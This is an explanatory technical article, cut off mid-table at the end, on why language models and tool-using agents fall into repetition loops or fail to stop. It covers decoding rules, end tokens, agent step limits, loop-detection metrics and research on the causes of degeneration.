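# Repetition and Stuck Loops in Language Models and Agents

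## How a language model writes, and the ways its output can end

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, with each piece depending on everything before it. Usually the text comes to an end and the program stops. Sometimes the model instead writes the same sentence over and over, or repeats the same argument in slightly different words. If it has tools, such as a file reader or a web browser, it may also make the same useless call again and again. People who work on these failures call them repetition, degeneration, looping or getting stuck, but don't always use these terms in the same way.

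*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenThinker-3 1.5B, a small open model that writes out its working before it answers, got stuck on a problem from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. In the problem, twelve letters are randomly split into six pairs, and each pair is written in alphabetical order as a two-letter word. The task is to find the probability that the alphabetically last of the six words contains G. The model counted the possible pairings correctly. It then restated several times how to put two letters in alphabetical order, moved on, and came back to the same point. Finally, it kept repeating one sentence, "Therefore, the word is the same as the pair sorted", without ever moving on.

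The second example comes from an agent, which is a language model plus software that lets it take actions such as opening files, running commands and searching the web. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly called one tool with identical arguments. In one case, an agent kept trying to read a file that did not exist, although nothing about the file was going to change between attempts.

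### Tokens and the choice of the next one

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and writes them one at a time. The usual way to build the list of tokens is to start from single characters and repeatedly merge the most common neighbouring pair. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) works through a toy example with the string "abcababc". Replacing the most common pair, "ab", with a new symbol, "d", gives "dcddc". Replacing "dc", now the most common pair, with "e" gives "ede", which has three symbols instead of the original eight. The same procedure on a large body of English gives a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, in which most of the common words are single tokens and rarer words are split into pieces. The model receives each token as an integer, its position in the list.

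Given the text so far, which engineers call the context, the model computes one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If token $k$ has score $z_k$, its probability of coming next is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and $\tau$ is the temperature, a number that the user or the software sets. Suppose only three tokens were in play, with scores 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Halve the temperature and they sharpen to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Double it and they flatten to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The order of the candidates never changes, only how far ahead the leader is.

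The model's work at each step ends with those probabilities. Something still has to pick a token, and the rule that does so is the decoding rule. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. It is the same as temperature 0: the formula breaks down there, but as $\tau$ shrinks towards zero the leader's probability goes to one. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, so that a token with probability 0.09 comes up about nine times in a hundred. (Many systems first drop the unlikeliest tokens, or mark down tokens that have already appeared.)

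Greedy decoding sounds as if it should produce the most probable text, and it generally doesn't. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \prod_{m=1}^{n} p(x_m \mid x_1,\dots,x_{m-1})$$

Suppose one opening token has probability 0.6 and its best continuation has probability 0.3, while another opening token has probability 0.4 and its best continuation has probability 0.9. Greedy decoding picks the first token and produces a pair with probability 0.18, missing the pair with probability 0.36. Checking every possible text would find the most probable one, but the number of texts grows exponentially with length, so this is infeasible. Beam search is the usual compromise. It keeps several partial texts, say the five most probable, extends each by one token, keeps the five most probable results, and repeats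 this until it can return the most probable finished text it has found.

Whatever the rule, the chosen token is added to the context, and the model computes new scores from the longer text. Greedy decoding and sampling never revise a token once it is chosen. Later predictions depend on the model's own words just as they depend on the user's.

While the whole text still fits in the context, a model in a loop does not return to an earlier state. Each repeat makes the context longer by one copy of the phrase, so the model has to produce the phrase again from an input it has not had before. Determinism alone therefore doesn't explain a loop that lasts thousands of tokens, because greedy decoding guarantees the same output only for the same input (small numerical differences between machines aside).

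### The end token

There is always a most probable next token, so this procedure does not stop by itself. The vocabulary includes a special end token, and when the model produces it, the program running the model stops generating text. Baptista and colleagues express this mathematically as a rule that every position after the end token gets a blank filler token with probability one.

A model learns to predict the end token the same way it learns to predict any other token. Developers put an end token after each training document, and training raises its probability in contexts like those where documents ended. Developers train chat models further on sample conversations in which a marker ends every reply, so the end token in these models marks the end of a turn. Baptista and colleagues print sample outputs from the Qwen-2.5 family that include both kinds of end token. The general model ends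 a one-word answer with an end-of-text marker, and the instruction-tuned model ends a French translation with an end-of-message marker.

The end token therefore competes with every other token at every step, and how often it wins depends on the decoding rule. If the token with score 0 in the earlier three-token example is the end token, sampling at temperature 1 would end the text at this step about 9 times in 100, and sampling at temperature 0.5 would end it fewer than 2 times in 100. Greedy decoding would never end it, however often the same scores recurred, because it picks the end token only when that token scores higher than every other candidate.

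Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, are trained to write a long working-out before the answer. Typically, one marker ends the working-out, the answer follows, and the ordinary end token ends the whole output. A run can get stuck before either the marker or the end token. OpenThinker-3 got stuck in its working-out and never reached an answer. Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model that Pipis and colleagues also tested, often found the answer and moved on to present it, but then repeated phrases like "We'll produce answer in plain text" indefinitely. By then, any sensible completion condition (whatever must hold for a task to count as finished) was already satisfied or a few tokens away, but the model still did not produce the end token. Finding an answer does not by itself make a model produce the end token, so training has to link the two.

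### The agent cycle

An agent adds a second cycle around the first. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in OpenAI's coding agent, and its outline is common among agents. The software sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of available tools, and the user's request. The model writes either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the software runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt, and calls the model again. Within a turn, the new prompt normally begins with an exact copy of the old one, so a failed call and its error message stay in the prompt, along with any earlier failed calls.

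The cycle ends when the model writes a message with no tool call in it. In Codex, as in many other designs, this is the only criterion for being finished. Bolin notes that the message may be a question to the user instead of a result, so the ending means only that control returns to the user. The cycle ends the same way whether the model has completed the job, given up on it, or written "now I'll run the tests" and left out the call.

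A stuck agent therefore fails at a different point from a stuck text. An agent that tries to read the same missing file forty times has ended all forty messages normally, but every message contained a tool call, so the agent kept running. An engineer who checked each model call separately would find nothing wrong.

Some designs ask for more than silence about tools. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* has a dedicated completion tool, which the model calls with a summary and a status of success or failure. Its runs can end in four ways:

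- the model calls the completion tool;
- it writes a reply with no tool call, and no error is outstanding;
- three attempts in a row to prompt it out of an error fail;
- the number of iterations reaches a set limit.

In the first two the model's own output ends the run. In the others the software does.

### Outside limits, and what they hide

An outside limit is a cap on tokens, steps, time or money that stops a run whatever the model does. Every model has at least one built-in limit, its context window, which is the most text it can handle in one call. Baptista and colleagues give a context window of 4,096 tokens for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, an open model from 2023, and up to 128,000 for later Llama models. Developers usually add a tighter cap. Pipis and colleagues, for example, allowed their reasoning models 30,000 tokens a run.

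Filling the context window does not always end an agent's run. When a conversation in Codex passes a set length, the software automatically replaces the history with a shorter stand-in and continues. This is useful for long jobs, but a stuck agent may never run out of room, so it needs another limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a hard limit on steps, with 50 as its example, and OpenAI's toolkit for building agents raises an error when a run exceeds its maximum number of turns.

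A developer can also leave the limit out. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines code from the open-source project Bisheng that calls a model, checks a status field in the reply, and repeats as long as that field indicates a tool call. When the call is a web search, each pass adds two messages to the history and sends the whole history back to the model. The code has no cap on calls and no timeout. It does contain a break command, but the command exits only an inner loop and leaves the outer one running. Only the model's output can end the program, so nothing in the code stops it if the model gets stuck requesting tool calls.

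Sometimes a person ends the output. In the forum thread *Gemini repeats itself, sometimes in infinite loops*, a Google employee who had built his own coding tool on Gemini 2.5 Pro describes the model repeating the same sentences until he stopped the run.

Caps are necessary, but they make it hard to see when a model has failed to stop on its own. From outside, a run that the model ended looks much like one that the software cut off, since the text stops either way. A low cap makes this worse, because a model cut off at 3,000 tokens might have finished at 3,100 or continued indefinitely. Caps also distort the mean response length. A looping run under a 30,000-token cap is counted as 30,000 tokens, even though there is no known limit to how long it would have run.

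In a well-known incident from the summer of 2025, Gemini failed more than 20 times to fix a bug in a user's program and then wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times in a row, according to PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's 'cautiously optimistic'*. Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, called it an "annoying infinite looping bug", but the repetition did stop. The user probably didn't stop it, because he had walked away from the machine. The published account doesn't show whether the model eventually produced its end token or reached a cap, which would be rather different bugs.

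Good software can further hide a model's failure to stop. *RADAgent* (2026) describes an agent that runs DNA-sequencing analyses on open models. Its logs contain 14 cases where the software detected the model repeating tool calls. A prompt to write a summary ended 12 of those loops. The other two continued until they reached the cap on calls, and were then handled by a later component that checks the files on disk and has a routine for runs that have used up their budget. This is the right outcome for the user, but it makes those two cases easy to miss when counting how often the model fails to stop.

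The easiest remedy is to record why each run ended. Most commercial model services return a status code with every reply that shows whether the model produced an end token or hit a length cap, and an agent's software can log the equivalent for a whole run. This record doesn't show what the model was doing when it hit the cap. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) describes open models repeating a line until they exhaust the token budget, in their reasoning and even inside a tool call, in which case the software never receives a complete request to run. But a model can also hit a cap in the middle of long, productive work. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) therefore labels a run as persistent looping only if it reaches the cap and its wording keeps recurring, and has a separate label for excessive reconsideration without that kind of repetition.

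## What counts as a loop

Four terms separate the failures that people call looping or getting stuck:

- A verbatim loop is the same string of tokens repeated over and over.
- A semantic loop is the same content returning in different words, with no progress.
- An action loop is an agent repeating an action, or a short cycle of actions, with no progress on its task.
- Non-termination is a run in which the model never produces the end token, so that only an outside limit stops it. For an agent, it is a run in which the model never sends whatever the software accepts as the end.

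Non-termination concerns how a run stops, while a loop concerns what is in it. Either can occur without the other:

| | The model ends the output | Only an outside limit ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats | A song with a chorus | OpenThinker-3 restating that a word is "the pair sorted" |
| Does not repeat | An ordinary answer to a question | A model reciting the digits of pi |

Gemini's 86 copies of "I am a disgrace" were a verbatim loop, whichever way the run ended.

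*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "termination miss" for an agent that keeps reasoning or calling tools after giving its final answer. A termination miss need not be a loop, since the agent may do something new at every step, and it need not be non-termination, since the agent may still stop by itself a little later.

### Counting repeats in a text

The usual measure of verbatim repetition is the n-gram repetition rate, where an n-gram is any run of n consecutive words or tokens:

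$$\text{repetition rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of distinct } n\text{-grams}}{\text{number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

"The cat sat" written three times contains eight bigrams (n-grams with n = 2), but only three distinct ones: "the cat", "cat sat" and "sat the". The repetition rate is 1 − 3/8, or 62.5%. With a hundred copies, it would be 99%.

The choice of n matters because ordinary prose often reuses single words. In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) found that 49% of the words in human text had already appeared in the 128 words before them. They also measured repeated n-grams, mainly with n = 4, which made up 0.5% of human text and 43% of the text that a model of the time wrote with greedy decoding.

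A repetition rate computed over a whole text can miss a loop that starts late. If a model reasons sensibly for 20,000 tokens and then repeats a short phrase for 1,000 more, the loop adds only about five percentage points to the rate. To avoid this problem, *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026), a study of models that listen and talk at the same time, scores overlapping windows of 32 words. It counts a model as repeating only when two windows in a row reach a rate of 30%, so that a brief stutter doesn't count. This method misses a repeated 60-word paragraph, because no window is long enough to contain any part of it twice.

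Pipis and colleagues instead use a yes-or-no test, which counts a response as looping if some 30-token string appears in it at least 20 times. Longer repeated blocks need more text to reach this threshold. If a block of $L$ tokens repeats without a break, the same 30-token string recurs every $L$ tokens, so its twentieth copy is complete after $19L + 30$ tokens. That is 125 tokens for a five-token phrase and 3,830 for a 200-token paragraph. Under their cap of 30,000 tokens, a block longer than about 1,577 tokens can't reach 20 copies even if the model repeats it from beginning to end. For example, a response that repeated the same 2,000-token solution until it reached the cap would not count as looping.

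The test is strict to avoid counting harmless repetition as looping. When Pipis and colleagues loosened it from 30 tokens and 20 copies to 10 tokens and 10 copies, the share of QwQ-32B's responses counted as looping rose from 4% to 49%. They read responses that only the looser test had flagged, and nearly all were harmless, such as a solution that kept using one algebraic expression. Small changes to the original thresholds made little difference. For chat models that don't write out long reasoning, they required only 10 copies because the responses are shorter, so the threshold depends on the kind of text they expected.

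### Text that ought to repeat

A chorus is easy to distinguish from a loop. In a 300-word song with a 40-word chorus sung four times, about 37% of the four-word strings are repeats, not far below the 43% in the greedily decoded text from 2019. But the 30-token test doesn't count the song as a loop, because the test requires 20 copies and the chorus appears only four times.

The decimals of 1/7 are a harder case because the same six digits repeat forever (0.142857142857…). Suppose a user asks for 300 of them and the model writes them all correctly, one token per digit. Only six of the 297 four-digit strings are distinct, so the repetition rate is 98%, and the 30-token test flags the answer after 144 digits.

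*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) uses the task to decide what counts as a loop. Its benchmark, LoopBench, has 700 problems of types that tend to produce loops, including long division. Repeating digits count as a loop only when the repeating stretch exceeds 500 tokens, because no problem in the set asks for more than 500 digits. The 300 decimals of 1/7 are therefore not counted as a loop. But if the user had asked for only ten decimals, the same output would be a failure to stop, and the 500-token rule would miss it.

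Repetition is visible in the text, but whether the model is stuck depends on the task and on what counts as progress. If a user asks for all the decimals of 1/7, a good answer gives the six digits once, says that they repeat, and stops.

Reciting pi presents the opposite problem, a high repetition rate without a loop. Pi is irrational, so its digits never end or settle into a cycle, and a model could recite them until it reached the cap. But only 10,000 four-digit strings are possible, so at least 90% of the four-digit strings in the first 100,000 digits must be repeats. The repetition rate of ordinary text also rises with length, though much more slowly, because its vocabulary is finite. Repetition rates are therefore comparable only between texts of similar length. The 30-token test correctly doesn't count pi as a loop, because the chance of any 30-digit string appearing 20 times is negligible.

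### Long work that ends

Some correct answers are both long and repetitive. The Tower of Hanoi, one of the puzzles in LoopBench, asks for the moves that carry a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Ten disks take $2^{10} - 1 = 1{,}023$ moves. 512 of them move the smallest disk, and only three of those 512 are distinct. One sequence of three moves recurs about 85 times. Three moves written as sentences take roughly 30 tokens, so the 30-token test can flag a perfect solution as a loop.

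Yet each move brings the puzzle closer to the end, and the text stops after the last one. A test that required back-to-back copies, as Duan and colleagues do when they count digits, would not flag it as a loop, because no sequence of moves is immediately repeated. A larger disk has to move between any two moves of the same disk, so the largest disk in any stretch of moves moves exactly once. If the stretch consisted of two identical halves, that disk would have to move twice.

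Length alone is also a poor guide to whether a model is looping. When Pipis and colleagues raised the temperature, most of the looping disappeared, but the small OpenThinker models still wrote longer responses than QwQ-32B, the larger model that had produced their training examples. Reasoning is merely long if its later parts still change something, for example by ruling out a case or catching an error, whereas another thousand tokens of a loop would make no progress on the problem. A model that checks a correct answer five times is wasteful, but it isn't stuck if it then stops without an outside limit cutting it off.

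### When the wording changes

Neither string test works when a model retries the same proof in new words. Pipis and colleagues give an example from OpenThinker-3 1.5B, which had to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The model correctly worked out that the digits in the odd positions must add up to 18, and so must those in the even positions. It then chose a value for the last digit but left it out of the sum, requiring the other three even-position digits to add up to 18. This led to a contradiction. The model started again several times, making the same mistake and reaching the same contradiction each time.

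Starting again after a contradiction is good practice if the new attempt drops whatever caused it. An attempt that repeats the mistake is part of a semantic loop, even if the wording is new. Counting repeated strings would miss that loop and would wrongly flag an attempt that corrects the mistake in nearly the same wording.

Duan and colleagues tried to detect semantic loops from a model's internal activations. They averaged the activations over each sentence, sorted the sentences into 200 clusters, and tracked the order in which the clusters appeared. In the two models they examined closely, the clusters began to cycle while the wording still varied, and verbatim repetition came later. The method requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models don't have. The recurring clusters also consisted largely of self-doubt ("Wait", "But", "Maybe"), which is common in useful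 checking too. Their alarm, based on the same activations, caught 64% to 76% of loops before they turned verbatim, depending on the model, but it also went off in 24% to 34% of normal runs.

Progress can sometimes be measured directly. For the problem about pairing twelve letters, Pipis and colleagues listed the insights needed to solve it, such as the fact that no pair can contain two letters from H to L. They then had GPT-5 check whether each continuation of the reasoning contained at least one of these insights. This comes much closer to the definition of a semantic loop than counting strings does, but it only works if somebody already knows how to solve the problem.

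### When an agent repeats an action

Agents are easier to check in one respect, because their software records every tool call. The simplest test reduces each call to a fingerprint $f(a_t)$, where $a_t$ is the call at step $t$, and looks back over a sliding window of the last $w$ calls. It flags the call if the fingerprint has now come up at least $r$ times:

$$\#\{\, i : t-w \le i < t,\ f(a_i) = f(a_t) \,\} \ge r - 1$$

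The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* fingerprints each call by the tool's name and arguments and keeps the last 20 fingerprints. This method would miss an agent that cycles through 25 files, because each call drops out of the window before it recurs. It would also miss an agent that rewords its search query every time. Exact matching works even less well for agents that click on a screen, because two clicks on the same button rarely land on the same point. *CANDID* (2026) therefore counts actions of the same type aimed at nearly the same place, then prompts the model to judge whether the next action would continue a loop without progress.

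A fingerprint of the call alone can wrongly flag polling as a loop. An agent that has started a long job on a server should check periodically whether the job is done, and it makes the same call each time. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these false alarms by counting a step as looping only if an earlier step made the same call with the same arguments and got the same result. Polling that returns "47% done" and then "48% done" is not flagged, but polling that returns "pending" twice is, even though the agent may be right to wait. The rule would also miss a useless repeated call whose result includes the current time, because the result is always new.

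Chen and colleagues compare each step with the whole history and count a run as looping if it contains even one repeat. This catches long cycles, but it also includes agents that soon recover. In their tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro with a shortened history, looping runs failed more often than the others (48% against 12%), but about half of the looping runs still succeeded.

Other tests look for repeated sequences. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) gave models a mechanical puzzle with four movable joints. The model chooses one joint per step and has at most 20 steps. They define an action loop as any sequence of three or more actions that appears at least twice in a trial. With only four joints, this definition is easy to meet. Twenty random choices contain 18 three-step sequences, drawn from just 64 possible ones. These form 120 pairs that don't overlap, so an agent choosing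 at random would produce about two matching pairs per trial. Repeating a sequence can also be sensible here, since what a joint does depends on the positions of the others. Zenkri and Brock found fewer successes where loops were more common (a correlation of −0.69), but failed trials use all 20 steps and so have more chances to repeat a sequence.

Bi and colleagues put progress into the test itself. Their software takes a group of $k$ steps and the $k$ steps that follow it:

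$$A_t = (n_{t-k},\dots,n_{t-1}), \qquad B_t = (n_t,\dots,n_{t+k-1})$$

A language model judge compares the two groups position by position, using each step's purpose, action, reasoning and result. The run contains a loop if, for some $t$, the second group repeats the first in substance with no visible progress. With $k = 2$, this test detects an agent that alternates between two actions, even if it describes them differently each time. It can also avoid flagging an agent that is polling, if the judge recognizes that waiting is part of the task. The test may miss an agent that does something else between two identical attempts, because it compares only neighbouring groups.

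The test is slow because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of candidate groups. Bi and colleagues measured it at about 85 seconds, longer than their check for any other kind of failure. Its accuracy also depends on the judge's accuracy. When Bi and colleagues inserted known faults into a set of runs, the complete system identified the right kind of failure 42% to 46% of the time across all ten kinds they distinguish. Loops may be easier or harder to identify than the rest.

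## Why the most likely text is repetitive, and what training has to do with it

Verbatim loops drew researchers' attention in 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2. The model wrote fluent prose when software sampled its tokens, but it usually fell into a loop when software always took the most probable token. Proposed explanations include the decoding rule, the training objective, repetition in the training data, and the fact that a deterministic process with finitely many states must eventually cycle. Researchers still don't agree on one cause. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on small models that turn images of documents into text, says the problem has no single root cause and warns against treating it as only a failure of decoding.

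### The most probable continuation

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) continue the openings of web documents for up to 200 tokens. For each decoding rule, they compared 5,000 continuations with the human text. They counted a continuation as looping if it ended with at least three copies of a phrase of two or more tokens.

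They also measured perplexity, which shows how predictable a text is to a model:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}\log p(x_m \mid x_1,\dots,x_{m-1})\right)$$

The inverse of perplexity is the average probability (geometric mean) the model gave each token. A perplexity of 12.38 means about 8% per token, and 1.50 means about 67%.

| Text | Perplexity | Ends in a loop |
|---|---|---|
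| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search with 16 partial texts | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.7 from the 40 likeliest tokens | 3.48 | 8.86% |

Every machine-written row uses the same model, so the decoding rule clearly matters. But text sampled at temperature 1 was less predictable than human text and often incoherent. Holtzman and colleagues therefore proposed a compromise, nucleus sampling, which samples only from the more likely tokens.

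Measured by perplexity, human text was far less probable per token than the loops that beam search produced. Even if beam search missed text that the model considered more probable than the loops, finding it would not have moved the output towards human writing.

The most probable text need not look like ordinary text, even if the model is perfect. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads. But roughly $10^{28}$ sequences have 60 heads, so a real run has about 60 heads and practically never has 100. Similarly, a writer has several reasonable next words at most points, so a text that always uses the most predictable one is very unusual.

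Holtzman and colleagues suspected that human language makes this worse. People avoid stating the obvious, so their text rarely stays highly predictable for long. They inferred that larger models trained the same way were unlikely to solve the problem. In *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023), Li, Lan and colleagues later tested Meta's open OPT models with greedy decoding. Repetition fell sharply as the models grew to 6.7 billion parameters, but further growth helped less and less, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself heavily.

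None of this explains why the predictable text is a loop. The coin's most probable sequence is repetitive because each flip is independent of the earlier ones. A language model's predictions depend on the text it has already written, so it could in principle give a third copy of a sentence a very low probability. But Holtzman and colleagues found that GPT-2 gave most phrases a higher probability with each repeat.

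A long loop is less probable than no text at all. At 67% per token, a 200-token continuation has a probability of about $10^{-35}$, so stopping immediately is far more probable even if the end token has only a one-in-a-billion chance. Holtzman and colleagues saw this with a prompt about a herd of English-speaking unicorns. Beam search that kept 32 partial texts repeated the name of a Mexican university, but with 64 or more it returned an empty text. Wider beams produced fewer loops largely because they produced shorter texts. Loops are therefore probable only compared with other long texts, or when tokens are chosen one at a time, as in greedy decoding.

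### What a finite number of states can explain

Greedy decoding is deterministic, and a deterministic process with finitely many states must eventually cycle. Suppose a model reads only the last $W$ tokens and has a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. There are $V^W$ possible windows, and each window determines the next one. Unless the model produces its end token first, some window must recur within $V^W$ steps, after which the model repeats the tokens it generated between the two occurrences forever.

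The argument is valid, but it can't explain loops that start within 200 tokens, because no state can recur until the window is full. With a vocabulary of $V = 50{,}000$ and a window of $W = 4{,}096$ tokens, there are about $10^{19{,}247}$ windows. A repeat usually comes well before every window has been visited, but if each window led to another chosen at random, the first repeat would still take about $1.25\sqrt{V^W}$ steps on average, which is more than $10^{9{,}600}$ tokens.

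Even a model with a two-token window has 2.5 billion possible states, and with random successors it would generate about 63,000 tokens before repeating one. If such a model loops much sooner, the cause must be the successors it has learned.

An extreme case is a model that predicts each word from only the word before it. Under greedy decoding, each word then has exactly one successor, as Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*. As soon as a word such as "the" appears a second time, the model repeats the words that followed it the first time, and continues to repeat them indefinitely. Real models avoid this because they also use the words before "the".

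A longer context window seems to weaken the tendency. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, looked for runs that settle on one token and repeat it forever. These runs disappeared in four of six models when the window was widened to 16 tokens. Longer cycles must still exist at that width, but a run may take an extremely long time to reach one.

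In a short loop, the model responds to four copies of a sentence the same way it responded to three, and this response comes from training rather than determinism.

### Training on the next token

Developers train a language model on human text by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

which rewards the model for giving a high probability to each token that the human author actually wrote. Welleck and colleagues argued that this objective is a primary cause of repetition, for two reasons. It improves the whole list of probabilities without paying special attention to which token comes first, although greedy decoding uses only the first. It also scores one token at a time, with no penalty for what happens when the model continues from its own mistakes.

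Welleck and colleagues gave the model human text, so that its own earlier output couldn't affect the result, and recorded its top choice for each next token. That choice had already appeared in the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for human text. The model's top choices included about 11,600 distinct tokens, compared with 18,900 in the human text.

These figures show what happens when software always takes the top token, but they don't show that the model's probabilities are wrong. Someone guessing tosses of the 60% coin should guess heads every time, even though only 60% of the tosses land heads. A language model with perfectly accurate probabilities could show the same kind of gap, because its top choices would favour common words and words already in use.

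Welleck and colleagues had more direct evidence. Repetition fell when they used unlikelihood training, which changes the objective to explicitly lower the probability of unwanted repeats. But a remedy can work without removing the cause, just as banning repeated phrases from the output would stop verbatim loops whatever caused them. Unlikelihood training was also only partly effective when Li and colleagues retested its token-level version. With greedy decoding, it reduced the share of repeated four-word strings from 33% to 23%, compared with 0.3% in human text.

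The second complaint leads to the theory of exposure bias. During training, the model always continues text written by humans, but when it generates text, it continues its own output. An early mistake may leave it continuing text unlike anything in its training, where it is likely to make another, and so on.

Chiang and Chen (2021), in *Relating Neural Text Degeneration to Exposure Bias*, looked for signs that exposure bias causes loops in GPT-2, which fell into a loop in 93% of their runs with greedy decoding. They reasoned that if it does, the model must make mistakes before the loop begins, and those mistakes must be serious enough to put its internal activations in an unfamiliar state.

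For the first condition, the researchers compared 50 generated passages with the real continuations, stopping before the phrase that would later loop. They could tell which was which 78% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When they also read the first copy of the phrase, their accuracy rose to 92%. They then used RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words from the text on both sides, as a more objective measure. By this measure, greedily decoded text was much less natural than human text soon after the prompt ended.

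For the second condition, they took GPT-2's activations for each generated token and counted how many activations from real text were close to them, at the same layer and nearly the same position in the text. They reported that the activations became less like those from real text, and concluded that exposure bias probably contributes to loops.

This evidence can support little more than a partial explanation. The theory requires both conditions, but neither is enough to establish it. The early mistakes might also come from the decoding rule, since always taking the most probable token produces unusual text even from a perfect model.

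A larger problem is that exposure bias explains why a model does badly in unfamiliar contexts, but not why it repeats itself there. Sampling at temperature 1 regularly picks unlikely tokens, and Holtzman and colleagues report that GPT-2 struggles to recover from them. It produces nonsense, but only 0.22% of its continuations contain a loop. If unfamiliar contexts were enough to cause loops, this sampling should have produced many of them. Chiang and Chen explain how a repeat grows into a loop by adding self-reinforcement, which is a separate mechanism from exposure bias.

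Researchers also disagree about how much exposure bias matters in general. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) questioned whether errors build up as a model writes. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) defended the theory, reporting that errors do build up and that perplexity doesn't capture this. The perplexity result is plausible because, when perplexity is measured on human text, the model never continues from its own words. Even if errors do build up, that explains little about why they would take the form of a loop.

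### Repetition in the training text

Fu and colleagues blamed language itself. They started from the model that remembers only one word and defined the inflow of a word $j$ as the sum of its probabilities after every possible preceding word:

$$\text{inflow}(j) = \sum_i p(j \mid i)$$

If "in" has a probability of 0.9 after "involved", 0.8 after "interested" and 0.9 after "located", those three words alone give it an inflow of 2.6. The average inflow over the vocabulary can't exceed 1, because the probabilities after any one word add up to at most 1. A word with high inflow is likely to follow many different words, so once it has appeared in a text, it is likely to appear again.

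To turn this into a measure of repetition, they put all the one-word probabilities into a matrix $B$, leaving out the end token, and defined

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{\operatorname{tr}(B^{2k})}{(\zeta n)^k}$$

where $n$ is the size of the vocabulary and $\zeta n$ is the average number of words that can follow a given word. The diagonal of $B^{2k}$ gives the chance that each word returns to itself after $2k$ steps, which is long enough to go round a loop of $k$ words twice. Tr adds up the diagonal. Greedy decoding reduces $\zeta n$ to 1, and $R$ can then become infinite.

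The theorem puts an upper limit on $R$ that rises with inflow, so low inflow guarantees little repetition, but it doesn't follow that high inflow causes a lot of it. The extension to ordinary language models assumes that the earlier context only adds small random deviations, averaging zero, to the one-word probabilities. That assumption fails once a model has started to loop, because the context then pushes its probabilities consistently towards another repeat.

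They also tried a practical test, merging pairs such as "involved in" into a single token so that the second word no longer followed so many different words. In a model trained on Wikipedia articles, this lowered the repetition rate from 21.5% to 15.6% when they sampled at reduced temperature. Greedy decoding without the merging gave 73.3%. Human raters, who scored 120 texts per method, hardly noticed a difference between the merged version and greedy decoding, giving them 3.40 and 3.34 for repetition. This is hard to reconcile with the large gap in the measured rates.

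Li and colleagues suggested a simpler explanation, that models repeat themselves because their training text does. They took five collections of text, including Wikipedia articles, court opinions and scientific papers, and sorted each by the share of repeated word pairs. They then split each collection into six parts with equal word counts and trained a separate GPT-2 on every part. The models trained on more repetitive parts wrote more repetitive text, and they amplified the repetition in their training data more than tenfold.

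The sorting probably separated texts by more than repetition. A page of sports results repeats more word pairs than a short story, but it also differs in many other ways. Li and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on complete collections. A model like GPT-2 draws on earlier words through a mechanism called attention. During training only, the researchers randomly hid repeated word pairs from attention, at a rate of 0.6, so that the model had to predict the next word without them. They called this repetition dropout.

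On the Wikipedia articles, repetition dropout reduced the share of repeated four-word strings in greedily decoded text from 32.64% to 2.14%. Hiding the same number of randomly chosen words reduced it only to 22.66%. Repetition dropout also reduced the rate from 42.22% to 3.49% on court opinions and from 67.91% to 11.10% on web pages.

This is strong evidence against blaming greedy decoding or the likelihood objective alone, because the experiment kept both and most of the repetition still disappeared. But the change also made the model worse at predicting human text, raising its perplexity on the Wikipedia articles from 21.98 to 28.26. Some of what the model learns from repetition is useful. An article about the lobster *Homarus gammarus* repeats the name "H. gammarus", and a good model should expect this. When Li and colleagues hid the earlier appearances of a repeated phrase from an ordinary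 GPT-2, the probability of such topic words fell noticeably, while the probability of grammatical repeats and stock phrases like "pair of" hardly changed.

They then claimed that the other explanations reduce to this one, because the remedies based on them work by penalizing repetition in the training data. They tested this by applying two earlier remedies to different sets of words. One merges high-inflow pairs, and the other trains the model to favour words that haven't yet appeared in the text.

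| Change to training | Share of words affected | Repeated four-word strings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 32.64% |
| Repetition dropout | 11.4% | 2.14% |
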